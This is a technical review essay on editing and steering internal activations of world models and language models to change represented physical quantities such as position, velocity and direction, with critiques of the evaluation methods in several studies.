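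The researchers could separate the two causes with data they presumably already have. Both methods set the 64 components to the same values at the ends of each path, so any difference in output there must come from the remaining components. A better baseline would move along the chord in the same 64 components and leave the others unchanged. The jumps between non-adjacent days would probably remain, because a line across the inside of a loop should produce them, but the factor of 2.8 might not. The imbalance doesn't arise in mountain car, because the encoder's activation has only 64 numbers and both methods replace all of them.

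The pullback result for language is also complicated by a penalty that the researchers added for months, letters and ages. It kept each activation's length close to that of the end points, to stop the optimiser from drifting towards unusually long activations. The researchers call these a "shortcut", which suggests that some unnatural activations also produce nearly the right outputs. If so, the outputs alone don't determine the curve, and natural-looking outputs don't guarantee that the activation behind them is natural.

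### Straight and curved steering elsewhere

Sarfati and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the mountain-car paper, compared the two methods too. They gave a language model a series of random numbers and steered its estimate of their mean. Steering in a straight line did change this estimate as intended, but it also widened the spread of the numbers that the model predicted. Following the fitted curve kept the spread nearly constant over part of the range. An independent reproduction on Llama 3.2 1B found the same difference.

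In the hobby project *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli found that straight-line steering can also move objects in a world model. The project edited the encoder activations of LeWorldModel in Push-T, a task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block. Small nonlinear probes, with an R² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames, served as the readout, and a separately trained decoder produced pictures. orikabeli tested the edits on 10 fixed frames with both the dot and the block near the centre. Each edit received a *selectivity* score, which compares how much the intended quantity moved with how much all the others moved. A score of 1 means that everything moved equally.

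Moving the activations along the direction of a ridge probe shifted the dot's measured position by 60 to 340 pixels. Larger steps moved it further, and the scene stayed coherent. Difference vectors worked less well, with a selectivity of no more than about 2. The likely reason is the same as in the brightness example. If the block tends to be further left in frames where the dot is further left, subtracting the two averages produces a vector that moves both. Copying parts of the activation from another frame also moved the dot, with a selectivity of 5.49 for moving it left, but only if the block had a similar angle in both frames. Adjusting single features of a sparse autoencoder failed.

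None of these methods could move the block without moving the dot nearly as much. According to orikabeli, the block only ever moves when the dot pushes it, so the encoder never had to learn to separate them and no edit can do so afterwards. The first half of this may be right, but the second half is too strong. Maes and colleagues found that linear probes read both positions from LeWorldModel accurately. Let w_d and w_b be the weights of such probes for one coordinate of the dot and of the block. Unless the two lists of weights point along the same line, the edit

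δ = Δ u / ‖u‖², with u = w_b − (w_d·w_b / ‖w_d‖²) w_d

raises the reading for the block by Δ and leaves the reading for the dot unchanged. It works by removing from the block's direction the part that it shares with the dot's. Whether a decoder would then draw the block in a new place is an open question, but it is one that an experiment could answer without retraining the encoder.

In the same project, orikabeli found that the dot's position can be read from many directions. After fitting a probe, they removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until no position information remained, which took about 21 rounds. A curved code would produce this result, because a coordinate stored as a set of waves affects many directions, but a network could also store several straight copies of the position. In both cases, a push along one direction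 changes one reading and leaves the others at the old position. The dot moved anyway, which suggests that the readouts relied mainly on the first direction.

The best layer for reading a position may be a poor place to edit it. In the first of the encoder's 12 layers, a linear probe already recovered the horizontal position of the T-shaped block with an R² of 0.73, against about 0.20 for an untrained network. But edits were hardly more selective than random ones until the ninth layer, and became effective only at the tenth.

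These experiments show that a straight edit can be useful, but not that it is better than a curved one, because orikabeli did not try steering along a fitted curve. The edits also started near the centre of the frame, where there is room to move in every direction. Orikabeli did not test whether the model's predictor worked with the edited activations.

### When a straight line is good enough

How far a chord strays from a curve depends on the length of the move and on how sharply the curve bends. If a stretch of curve has length ℓ and bends like a circle of radius R, the midpoint of its chord misses the curve by approximately

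ℓ² / (8R)

Ordinary activations do not lie exactly on the fitted curve either. If they typically scatter around it by a distance σ, the midpoint of the chord is no more unusual than a real activation as long as

ℓ < √(8Rσ)

For the semicircle code with a scatter of 0.05, this rule allows moves of up to 0.63 along the arc, or a fifth of the track. The limit grows with the square root of the scatter, so a code with a quarter of the scatter allows moves half as long. The rule is only a first check, because scatter in many dimensions can differ by direction, and a chord may leave the curve in a direction in which real activations never vary.

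For longer moves, a researcher can join short chords through the average activations at intermediate positions. With seven evenly spaced positions on the semicircle, each chord misses the arc by at most 0.034. This path uses the same labelled frames as the spline and is nearly as good apart from its corners. Comparing it with both the spline and the single chord would show how much of the benefit of manifold steering comes from following a smooth curve and how much from knowing the intermediate states.

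In networks with normalised activations, there is an even cheaper correction, which is to stretch every point on the chord back to the normal length:

z′ = L · c(t) / ‖c(t)‖

Here c(t) is the point on the chord and L is the usual length of an activation. If the code is a single arc of a circle centred on the origin and covers less than half a turn, restoring the length puts the activation exactly back on the curve, though the object moves at an uneven speed. The mountain-car curve appears to turn back on itself more than once, so restoring the length would probably not be enough for a long move along it. But it would show whether the blurred pictures come from activations that are too short or that point in a direction the encoder never produces.

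## Checking that an edited state behaves like a real one

A single decoded picture can show the car in the right place even if the rest of the model's state doesn't match that position. A stricter test is to edit the activation once, let the world model predict a series of steps without new observations, and compare the predictions with a simulator run started from the intended state. If the edit has moved the car to 0.4, the model should predict what a car at 0.4 would do.

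### What should change and what should not

To find out what should happen after an edit, the researcher saves the simulator's full state, changes one quantity in a copy, and runs both versions with the same actions. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) train world models on similar pairs of runs, which differ in the action rather than the state. Replaying a saved state reproduced the run exactly, so any difference within a pair comes from the intervention. They count a variable as responding if it ever differs between the two runs by more than a threshold, and penalise the model for predicting an effect on any other variable. One could check an activation edit against a similar list of the variables that should respond.

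Editing one coordinate of an object's position should not immediately change its other coordinate, its velocity or any other object. Later, the object's velocity will differ if it is now on a different slope, and a second object will take a different path if the edit causes or prevents a collision. An object that the edited one never touches, with or without the edit, should move exactly as before.

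The comparison has to run long enough for errors in the motion to show. Suppose the mountain car is at rest at −0.4 with its engine idle, and we move it to 0.4, as in the published steering run. The pull of gravity depends on cos(3 × position), and cos(−1.2) equals cos(1.2), so the car initially accelerates left at the same rate from either place. After 20 steps, a car that started at −0.4 has just passed the valley floor, while one that started at 0.4 is at 0.16 and moving two and a half times as fast. A world model that drew the car at 0.4 but kept applying the gravity of the old slope would misplace it by less than 0.001 after five steps, but by 0.09, or about 6 pixels, after 20.

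A suitable error measure is

E = √( (1/HK) Σₕ Σ_c ((ŷₕ,c − yₕ,c) / s_c)² )

Here ŷₕ,c is the model's prediction for coordinate c at step h, and yₕ,c is the simulator's value when it starts from the intended state. There are H steps and K coordinates, and s_c is the usual spread of coordinate c, which puts positions and velocities on one scale.

This average can hide a large error in one place. With eight coordinates, an error of 0.8 in one of them and none in the rest gives an E of only 0.28. A separate measure should therefore give the largest error, at the moment of the edit, among the coordinates that should not have changed:

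E_off = max |ŷ₀,c − y₀,c| / s_c

Two reference scores help to interpret E. The first is the same model's score after a real observation of the intended state, which measures how well the model can predict that future at all. The second is the score with no edit, which measures how much of the apparent success would occur anyway.

### Editing the velocity of two colliding discs

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran this test on two simulated discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. Their world model receives noisy positions and velocities as numbers rather than images. It receives them only during the first five steps and at the step of the edit. Its recurrent state has 192 numbers, 64 for each disc and 64 shared. In half of the training examples, one velocity component changed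 suddenly, so the model had already been trained on the kind of event that the edits imitate.

Each basic edit changes one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, in either direction. To find out how the state should change, Liu and Chen ran the model twice on each of 1,024 examples, once with the true observation at step 7 and once with an observation showing the new velocity. The difference between the two states,

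Δz = z_changed − z_true

is a list of 192 numbers. They stacked these lists into a table and applied a *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions that account for most of the differences and ranks them. They kept the first r directions as the columns of a table U.

The edit also needs an amount for each direction. A ridge regression predicts these amounts, c, from the requested velocity change and the current positions and velocities of both discs. The edited state is then

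z′ = z + Uc

The regression makes the method usable on new cases because the researcher no longer has to show the model the changed observation to find out what to add. It is a form of linear steering in which one part of the edit is proportional to the requested change, and the other is a correction that depends on the scene but not on the request. After one edit, the model runs for 12 steps on its own.

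An example passed if it met limits on five measures: the error in the changed velocity, the error in 13 derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the rollout error E, the off-target error E_off, and a check that the predicted motion obeyed the simulator's physics. At least 80% of a model's examples had to pass, both among runs without contact and among runs in which the discs would have collided.

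Liu and Chen tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 directions on three trained models. Four was the smallest number that succeeded on at least two of the models. They then made no further changes to the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained models.

| New model | Passed, no contact | Passed, with contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models met the 80% requirement in both columns, which was the success rule Liu and Chen had set in advance. The directions and regression from step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 without refitting. When they edited the state to change both velocity components of one disc, 90% of examples passed in the median model, compared with 97% when that model received the changed observation instead. Neither the directions nor the regression had been fitted on any two-component examples.

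The scene also has four velocity components. If the model represents each one along its own roughly straight direction, that would explain why two directions failed. Liu and Chen did not test three, and they do not assign a physical meaning to any single direction. They warn that four is not the size of the model's state. They estimate that only about 2 to 3% of the edit's effect remains within the four directions after one step, while the rest spreads through the other numbers in the state.

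The controls were an edit of zero, an edit for the wrong disc, an edit at the wrong time and a random edit of equal size. All four behaved as required, which for the random edit meant failing on all three new models.

The limits for single examples are loose, however. In runs without contact, an example can pass even if the changed velocity is wrong by 0.389 of its usual spread, or 0.14 to 0.16 in raw units. Without any edit, the error equals the size of the requested change, and two of the three sizes are below this limit. A rough calculation from the published scales suggests that an accurate model with no edit would usually pass the other four measures in those cases too. If the three sizes were equally common, up to two-thirds of the examples could pass without an edit. The evidence that the edits work therefore comes from meeting the 80% requirement, which they can't do without succeeding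 on many of the largest changes. The third model's 71.1% is not much higher than the pass rate might be with no edit. Separate results for each edit size would make this comparison clearer.

### What the velocity edits tell us about position

Liu and Chen also tried to edit position by shifting one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 in an arena about 9.5 units wide. The intended edit passed the rollout test on all three models at every size, but so did a random edit and no edit. The test also didn't distinguish the intended edit from one aimed at the wrong disc. They conclude that the position edits don't meet their standard of evidence, but that this doesn't show that position is absent or impossible to edit.

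The shifts were probably too small for any edit to succeed. The usual spread of a position coordinate is between 0.56 and 0.69, so even the largest shift is at most 0.36 of the spread. If the limits from the velocity test applied here, a model that ignored the shift would pass every time, so even a perfect edit could not do better. A shift of several disc radii would be a fairer test.

The velocity results also give some evidence about position, because later positions depend on velocity. A step lasts 0.25 time units, so changing a disc's velocity by 0.264 shifts it by 0.79 over 12 steps if nothing is in its way. To pass, the model has to use the new velocity when it predicts the positions that follow and, sometimes, a collision. Passing is good evidence that the model's dynamics connect velocity and position correctly, but it does not show that a researcher can overwrite a position directly.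 The model also receives coordinates as numbers rather than images, and images are one likely cause of curvature in a position code. Straight edits might work less well in a model that learns from pictures.

### An earlier test on a mass and spring

Before these edits, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) proposed four criteria for judging whether a network uses a physical quantity, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* They treated two as correlational evidence: a probe can recover the quantity from the activations, and models that encode it better predict better. They treated it as weak causal evidence if the quantity accounts for almost all of the variance in some layer's activations, and as strong causal evidence if replacing its value in the activations changes the output in a predictable way.

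They developed the criteria on a simpler problem, predicting y = wx after seeing examples with the same unknown w. They trained 25 small transformers and fitted a *reverse probe* to each, which predicts the activations from w and w². They then replaced each model's activations with those the probe predicted for w = 0.5. The outputs changed as intended in four models and partly in three others. In two more, some outputs matched 0.5 and others −0.5, as we would expect if the activations stored w², since both values have the same square. The remaining 16 models did not respond as intended.

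The main task was to predict a mass on a spring from a sequence of its positions x and velocities v. Without friction, the next position and velocity are

x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

where ω determines how fast the mass oscillates and Δt is the time between observations. The transformer receives neither and has to infer both from the sequence. The numbers multiplying x and v form a 2 × 2 table called a *matrix exponential*. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this exact method with two standard approximations.

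| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of edited models that beat guessing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with those the reverse probe predicted from the method's coefficients. When the method was the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still predicted better than guessing. The researchers also changed Δt or ω before computing the new activations, then checked whether the predictions matched a spring with the changed value. This check is an early form of the comparison with a simulator, applied to the law of motion instead of the object's position.

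Beating a guess is a weak test, since guessing here means always predicting the dataset average. The three methods are also hard to tell apart with probes, because their coefficients all depend on the same ω and Δt. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two methods scored nearly as well on these as on the real activations, so the model may not use these two approximations at all. The evidence was much weaker with friction added, because the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in the activations and the paper reports no intervention score.

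### The readout must be independent of the edit

An edit can pass a test just because the way the readout is defined guarantees that it will respond to that edit. The mountain-car paper's softmax readout comes close to this, since it uses points on the same curve as the steering. A simpler case is *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026), which tried to change how a video encoder represents physical plausibility.

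The encoder, VideoMAE, learned by filling in hidden patches of video and has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Alam used 360 labelled clips from the IntPhys benchmark, half of which show impossible events, such as an object passing through another. A linear probe on layer 5 distinguished possible from impossible clips with 70.1% accuracy. Alam rescaled the probe's weight vector w to length 1, giving v = w/‖w‖, and added αv to the activation of every patch, where α sets the strength of the edit. Alam then used the same probe to evaluate the result.

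The probe computes w·f + b, where f is the average activation over the patches. After an edit at layer 5 it computes

w·(f + αv) + b = w·f + b + α‖w‖

The score therefore changes by α‖w‖ for every clip, whatever the network has learned, and the same would happen with a probe that had random weights. The probe classified every clip as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5. The clips that changed label, 25% and 75% respectively, were those it had classified the other way before the edit.

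Alam also added the vector at each layer separately, at a strength of 10. Edits at layers 0 to 5 changed the label of 25% of clips, and edits at layers 6 to 11 changed none. The probe is at layer 5 and the network computes its layers in order, so later edits cannot affect it. As expected, the measured shift in the activations was exactly zero for those layers, so the lack of label changes there doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the physics representation is localised at layer 5 and earlier.

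Edits at layers 0 to 4 did pass through further computation before reaching layer 5. But each transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so part of a large added vector would reach layer 5 even if no layer used it. None of these results shows that the network's later layers use the direction.

A better readout would come after the last edited layer. It could be a new probe on the final layer, fitted to other clips, or a measurement on decoded video. In mountain car, for example, the car's position could be measured as the centre of its pixels in the decoded frame, without using the activations or the fitted curve. Comparing the edit with a random one would not be enough if the probe stayed the same. In a space with 768 axes, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to w, so it has to move the probe's score less than v does.

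### Edits that trigger unused computations

Even with a good readout, an edit may produce the right output through a computation the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural and edited activations for three common methods: adding a difference vector, reconstructing the activation with a sparse autoencoder, and replacing part of the activation with the same part from another input. With all three, the edited activations were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other.

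A simple example shows why swapping tends to do this. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive swapping produces points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The mountain car's positions and velocities don't fill a box either, because a car near the flag is usually moving right. Changing the position of a car that is rolling left to put it near the flag can therefore produce a rare combination, even if the edit is perfect.

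Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight table W, adding any δ for which Wδ = 0 has no effect on the result. To show how others mislead, Grant and colleagues constructed a network that classifies an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) with three units:

u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

u₂ = h₂ − 0.5

u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network replaces negative units with zero and adds up the rest. A positive sum means class A. The only natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. For class B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give 0. The third unit isn't positive for any of these four activations.

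The difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and a sum of 0.5, which changes the class to A. However, u₁ is now negative and u₂ is zero, and the whole sum comes from u₃, a unit that plays no part in natural classifications. Adding the same vector to the other B activation changes the class through u₁, which one of the natural A activations also uses.

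The hidden effect can also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a class C and an extra context number. After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), the network outputs A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. By the same formulas, natural activations produce C only when the number exceeds 1.25. In a world model, a similar edit might look right in the next frame and cause errors only when the car pushes left or reaches the wall. A rollout test should therefore vary the actions that follow the edit.

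As one remedy, they suggest projecting the edited activation onto the *convex hull* of the target class, the set of all weighted averages of its natural activations. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the sum falls to zero. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. But the projected activation is also unnatural. It is the average of the two natural A activations, yet the network doesn't assign it to A.

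Keeping an edited state inside the convex hull of real states does not help when the position code is curved. Linear steering moves the state along a straight line between two points on the curve. Every point on that line is a weighted average of its two ends, so the blurred midpoints already lie inside the hull. Projecting the edited state onto the fitted curve would remove them.

Another safeguard is to look for units that are active after the edit but never on ordinary inputs. This works for units that can switch fully off. The gates in the mountain-car model's recurrent layer vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so one would instead check whether their values, individually and in combination, fall outside the range seen on ordinary inputs.

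Grant and colleagues also tested a training penalty, for methods that learn which part of the activation to swap. For each edited activation z′ it adds

½‖z′ − z*‖² − ½ cos(z′, z*)

where z* is the average of natural activations with the intended values, and the cosine measures whether z′ and z* point the same way. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. Smaller distances in training also went with better results on classes left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.73. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance only lowers the risk of hidden effects, and that they have no general method for identifying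 the harmful ones.

For the car, z* would be the average activation over frames with the intended position and velocity. The fitted curve is close to this, but it averages over velocities.

### A short list of checks

- Compare the edit with random edits of equal size, and also with edits to a wrong but real position. In 64 dimensions a random edit usually leaves the curve, so it may blur the picture for that reason alone. An edit to a wrong position stays on the curve and tests whether the effect is specific.
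- Shuffle the position labels and repeat the steering. If the labels are shuffled before averaging, all the averages land near the overall mean and the edits become tiny. Shuffling the finished averages among the positions keeps the edits at a realistic size.
- Give every method an equal baseline. Competing methods should start from the same frames and change the same part of the activation. Report the score with no edit as well, separately for small and large moves.
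- Measure off-target effects on every quantity that should have stayed the same, including velocity and other objects, and report the largest error as well as the average.
- Hold out some positions. Fit the curve without one stretch of track, steer the car into that stretch, and compare the result with real frames from there. The gap should be wide enough to contain a bend, because a spline will cross a short, nearly straight gap easily.

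## Position in two dimensions, and motion in video models

The mountain car moves along a track, so one number gives its position and the activations representing that position form a curve. An object on a floor needs two numbers, x and y, so the activations representing its position form a surface. Much of the method still applies, including averaging the activations at known positions, fitting a smooth shape through the averages, and editing the shape's intrinsic coordinates instead of the activations. But there are many paths between two points on a surface, and editing x can now unintentionally change y.

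### Fitting a surface

The two-dimensional counterpart of the cubic spline is the *thin-plate spline*. Its name comes from a thin metal sheet, which settles into the shape with the least bending energy when pins hold it at given heights. For each activation entry f, the spline minimises

∬ (f_xx² + 2f_xy² + f_yy²) dx dy

among all surfaces that pass through the averages. The subscripts denote second derivatives, which measure how sharply the surface bends. The solution has the form

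f(x, y) = a + bx + cy + Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ² log rᵢ

where rᵢ is the distance from (x, y) to the i-th known position. The first three terms give a flat sheet, and each remaining term bends it around one known position. The weights must also satisfy Σwᵢ = Σwᵢxᵢ = Σwᵢyᵢ = 0, which keeps the bending energy finite. With 25 known positions there are 28 unknowns per entry and 28 linear equations.

The spline works whether or not x and y occupy separate parts of the activation. To find out if they do, take the average activations at the corners of a rectangle and compute

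D = μ(x₁, y₁) − μ(x₂, y₁) − μ(x₁, y₂) + μ(x₂, y₂)

If one part of the activation depends only on x and the rest only on y, D is zero, and a difference vector that moves the object to the right works equally well at every height. When the images of a small object in the four frames don't overlap, the frames are orthogonal vectors of length 1, so D has length 2. An encoder that keeps the geometry of the pixels would therefore need a different vector at each height to make the same sideways move.

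### A grid and a cylinder learned from a prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted thin-plate splines to Llama 3.1 8B, using a task that Core Francisco Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher assigns unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt lists the words visited by a 2,048-step random walk that never turns straight back, but doesn't mention the grid. After enough steps, the model gives high probability to the words next to the current one on the grid, and its activations for the words become arranged like the grid. A second version of the task uses a 9 × 9 grid that wraps around in one direction to form a cylinder.

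The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations for each square and fitted the surface to pass exactly through every average. For the cylinder, they also placed copies of each average one full turn above and below its angle, so that the surface would meet itself. The grid's surface was roughly half a sphere. They attribute the bulge to the random walk, which visits inner squares more often than those at the edge.

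They fitted a similar surface to the model's output probabilities. Distances along it correlated with distances along the activation surface at 0.99 for both graphs. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly, at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. The lower figure for the cylinder makes sense because a half-turn around a cylinder of radius 1 is 3.14 long on the surface but only 2 through the middle.

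The researchers measured distance "along the surface" on the route that is straight in grid coordinates, which need not be the shortest route on a curved surface. For example, two places at 60° north on opposite sides of a globe of radius 1 are 1.57 apart along their line of latitude but 1.05 apart over the pole. A planner's shortest path on the fitted surface could therefore pass through different squares from a path on which each coordinate changes at a steady rate.

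To steer the model, they moved between pairs of squares in 50 steps and averaged the results over five prompts. When they steered along the surface and changed only the vertical coordinate, probability moved steadily from row to row within the same column, and changing only the horizontal coordinate had the equivalent effect across columns. Straight-line steering made the position jump between the end points. The comparison isn't quite equal because, as with weekdays and months, the straight-line edits replaced the whole activation, while the surface edits replaced only 64 components of it.

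The way the surface was fitted also partly explains why the two coordinates can be controlled separately. The researchers used the true grid coordinates in the fit, so a vertical line on the surface must pass through the averages for the squares in one column. If inserting a square's average makes the model act as if the walk were on that square, steering along the line will keep the column fixed at every square. The points between squares are more informative, and leaving some squares out of the fit and then steering to them would be a harder test.

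These are positions on a graph. No object moves, and two words are close only because the walk steps from one to the other. The experiment shows that a network can represent two coordinates on a curved surface and that its later layers respond to both, but it does not test whether networks do the same with physical space.

### Networks that track their own location

A person walking in the dark can keep rough track of their location by adding up their steps and turns. Neuroscientists call this *path integration*, and they have trained recurrent networks to do it. At each step the network receives a velocity, but no image showing its position, and has to output its current position.

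Many units in these networks come to resemble *grid cells*, neurons that researchers first described in 2005. A grid cell is active at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. Cells that share the same spacing and orientation make up a *module*, and within a module they differ only by a shift. If f is the common pattern, a and b are the two steps that repeat the lattice, and φᵢ is the shift of cell i, then

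rᵢ(x) = f(x − φᵢ), with f(x + a) = f(x + b) = f(x)

where rᵢ(x) is the cell's activity at place x. Walking a distance a returns every cell in the module to its starting activity, so the activations trace a closed loop. Walking b traces another loop. A surface with two such independent loops is a *torus*, the shape of a doughnut's skin, and in 2022 Gardner and colleagues reported this shape in recordings of real grid cells.

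The room itself doesn't wrap around, so a single module gives the same activation to some places that are far apart, much as the mountain car's left wall and goal are far apart in the world but close together in activation space. Using several modules with different spacings resolves the ambiguity. On a line, for example, a module that repeats every 3 metres and one that repeats every 4 metres together distinguish places over a 12-metre range.

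Acosta, Dinc and colleagues examined how the torus changes when some places matter more than others in *Global Distortions from Local Rewards* (NeurIPS 2024). They started with a trained network in which more than 70% of the units counted as grid cells. Besides rewarding accurate positions, its training objective encouraged equal steps in the room to produce equal steps in activation space, so we can't conclude that position tracking alone produces a torus.

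They then trained it further with the position error at each place x multiplied by

1 + s(x)

where s is a bump at the centre of the room with a width of 5% of the room's side. They describe this as a reward, although the network receives nothing at the centre. Mistakes there simply cost more.

The torus disappeared when the extra training could also change the *readout weights*, which convert the network's activations into a position, but it survived when Acosta and colleagues froze those weights. They tested for the torus with persistent homology, which should find one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity in a torus. The module they presented had all of these before the extra training and after extra training with a frozen readout.

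Even with a frozen readout, the activity of individual units changed throughout the room. Some became active in rings around the centre, some in parallel bands and some almost everywhere. None of the lattices shifted towards the centre, although experiments on rats had suggested they might. The paper also proves that smoothly stretching the room leaves the torus intact. But rings and bands are not simply stretched lattices, so the proof doesn't explain why the torus survived in this network.

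Further training can replace the shape of a position code even if the network is still learning to report the same positions, so a shape fitted before that training may no longer work for steering. Freezing the readout prevents this because the old weights must still convert the new activations into positions, so the activations can't change freely.

### Speed and direction in large video encoders

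Real video contains many objects and comes without measurements of their velocities. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of physical quantities in large encoders trained on such video. It examines three sizes of V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting its own features for hidden parts of a video, and the giant version of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by predicting the hidden pixels.

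These encoders produce a separate list of numbers, called an activation, for each part of a clip. V-JEPA 2 divides a 16-frame clip into eight time steps of two frames each, and each step into 14 × 14 patches. This gives 1,568 *tokens*, each with an activation of 1,024 numbers in the large model. For most probes, Joseph and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens at a given layer.

Each clip in the main data set shows one ball rolling in a straight line across a floor, seen from above. The 392 clips cover eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, and seven random starting positions for each combination of direction and speed. Another 280 clips show balls that accelerate from rest.

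Linear probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the encoder. At about the same depth, which Joseph and colleagues call the *Physics Emergence Zone*, probes also began to distinguish possible from impossible events in the IntPhys benchmark. Their accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to between 85% and 95% in V-JEPA 2, then fell towards the last layers.

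The name may be an overstatement. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 stayed near chance at every layer on IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with more varied scenes. On clips with several moving objects, Joseph and colleagues did find that motion became easier to read out about one third of the way through the network, as before, but R² for individual objects was below about 0.4.

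The change in how the encoder stores direction is easier to interpret. In early layers, signals about direction depend on where the ball is, and no single patch has enough information to identify the direction. In V-JEPA 2 Large, individual patches begin to carry enough information between layers 7 and 8. From this depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half, so the encoder has separated the ball's direction from its position.

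To find out how the encoder works out direction, the researchers blocked attention between nearby tokens in these layers. Blocking it over a spatial range of seven patches barely affected the direction probe, whose R² fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Blocking it between tokens up to three time steps apart reduced R² to 0.83. Blocking it over smaller ranges in both space and time reduced R² to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. The encoder therefore seems to compare neighbouring patches over short intervals, as one would expect for detecting motion.

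Many individual units in these layers respond most strongly to one direction, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. The researchers fitted each unit's activity y to the direction θ with

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

and plotted the pairs (β₁, β₂), which formed a ring. They found no such ring in the first layer, and none for speed at any depth they show.

### Steering the direction of a ball

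Editing the ring had little effect on the ball's direction as read out by a probe. Joseph and colleagues therefore looked for other directions in activation space with the same information. As orikabeli did for the dot in Push-T, they fitted one linear probe after another, removing each probe's weight directions before fitting the next. Each probe predicted cos θ and sin θ. By their count, the ball's direction takes up roughly 40 to 50 features one third of the way through the network and up to 80 near the output.

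The number of dimensions depends on the procedure. For layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, one experiment stopped after 25 probes with two outputs each, for a total of 50 dimensions, but a table for the same layer lists 136.

To steer, they collected the probes' weight directions into a table V with perpendicular columns and split the activation x into two parts:

x = Vc + x_⊥

The vector c = Vᵀx holds the coordinates that the probes depend on, and x_⊥ is the rest of x. The edit replaces c with new coordinates c*, for which every probe outputs the target direction, and leaves x_⊥ unchanged. The main text reports an error above 80° for edits along a single probe and below 0.5° for edits using all of them.

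The second figure is weak evidence about what the encoder has learned. With K probes there are 2K readings to match and 2K coordinates to choose, so an exact solution generally exists. If the same probes defined the edit and measured the result, the error would be near zero whatever the encoder had learned. An appendix describes a fairer test, in which the researchers built the edit from 240 clips and measured the result with a new probe fitted to 103 others. The target direction was 90° for balls rolling in all eight directions. The average error was 82.9° without any edit, more than 50° with one to five probes, and 11.9° with 20. On unedited clips, the new probe missed the true direction by 4.9° on average.

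So the edits do generalise to another probe. But this probe reads the edited activations before any later part of V-JEPA 2 processes them. The experiment shows how widely direction is spread through that layer's activations, not that the model uses any of them to predict where the ball goes. One could test this by passing the edited activations to V-JEPA 2's predictor and checking whether its prediction has the ball further along the new path.

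When a model generates video, the effect of editing its activations is visible. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tests such edits on *diffusion models*, which produce a video by gradually removing noise. The activations were pushed towards rightward motion, using random seeds that normally produce a ball rolling left. Weak pushes did not change the ball's direction beyond chance variation. As the pushes got stronger, the whole video degraded before the ball reversed direction. When the push was the same for every token, it mostly affected the background, and the picture smeared or panned sideways.

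This doesn't contradict the 11.9° result, since the models differ and the push follows one direction per token instead of dozens. But it shows that the two readouts can differ greatly, because a probe can register a new direction even when no coherent video corresponds to the edited state.

### One coordinate or dozens of directions

The small mountain-car model seems to need one coordinate for position, while V-JEPA 2 seems to need dozens of directions for motion. Joseph and colleagues take the large number as evidence against compact physical variables of the kind a physics engine uses, but much of the contrast comes from counting different things.

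The mountain car's single number is an intrinsic coordinate, meaning that it gives the position along a curve. The curve bends through a 64-dimensional space, so moving along it can change all 64 numbers. A coordinate in a small model can also occupy many linear directions, as orikabeli's 21 rounds of probing for one dot showed. The direction of a rolling ball is also a single number, an angle. If the encoder stores the angle as a ring with several waves, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory, each wave adds two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. The probe scores for direction rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern from round to round, which Joseph and colleagues link to these sine and cosine pairs.

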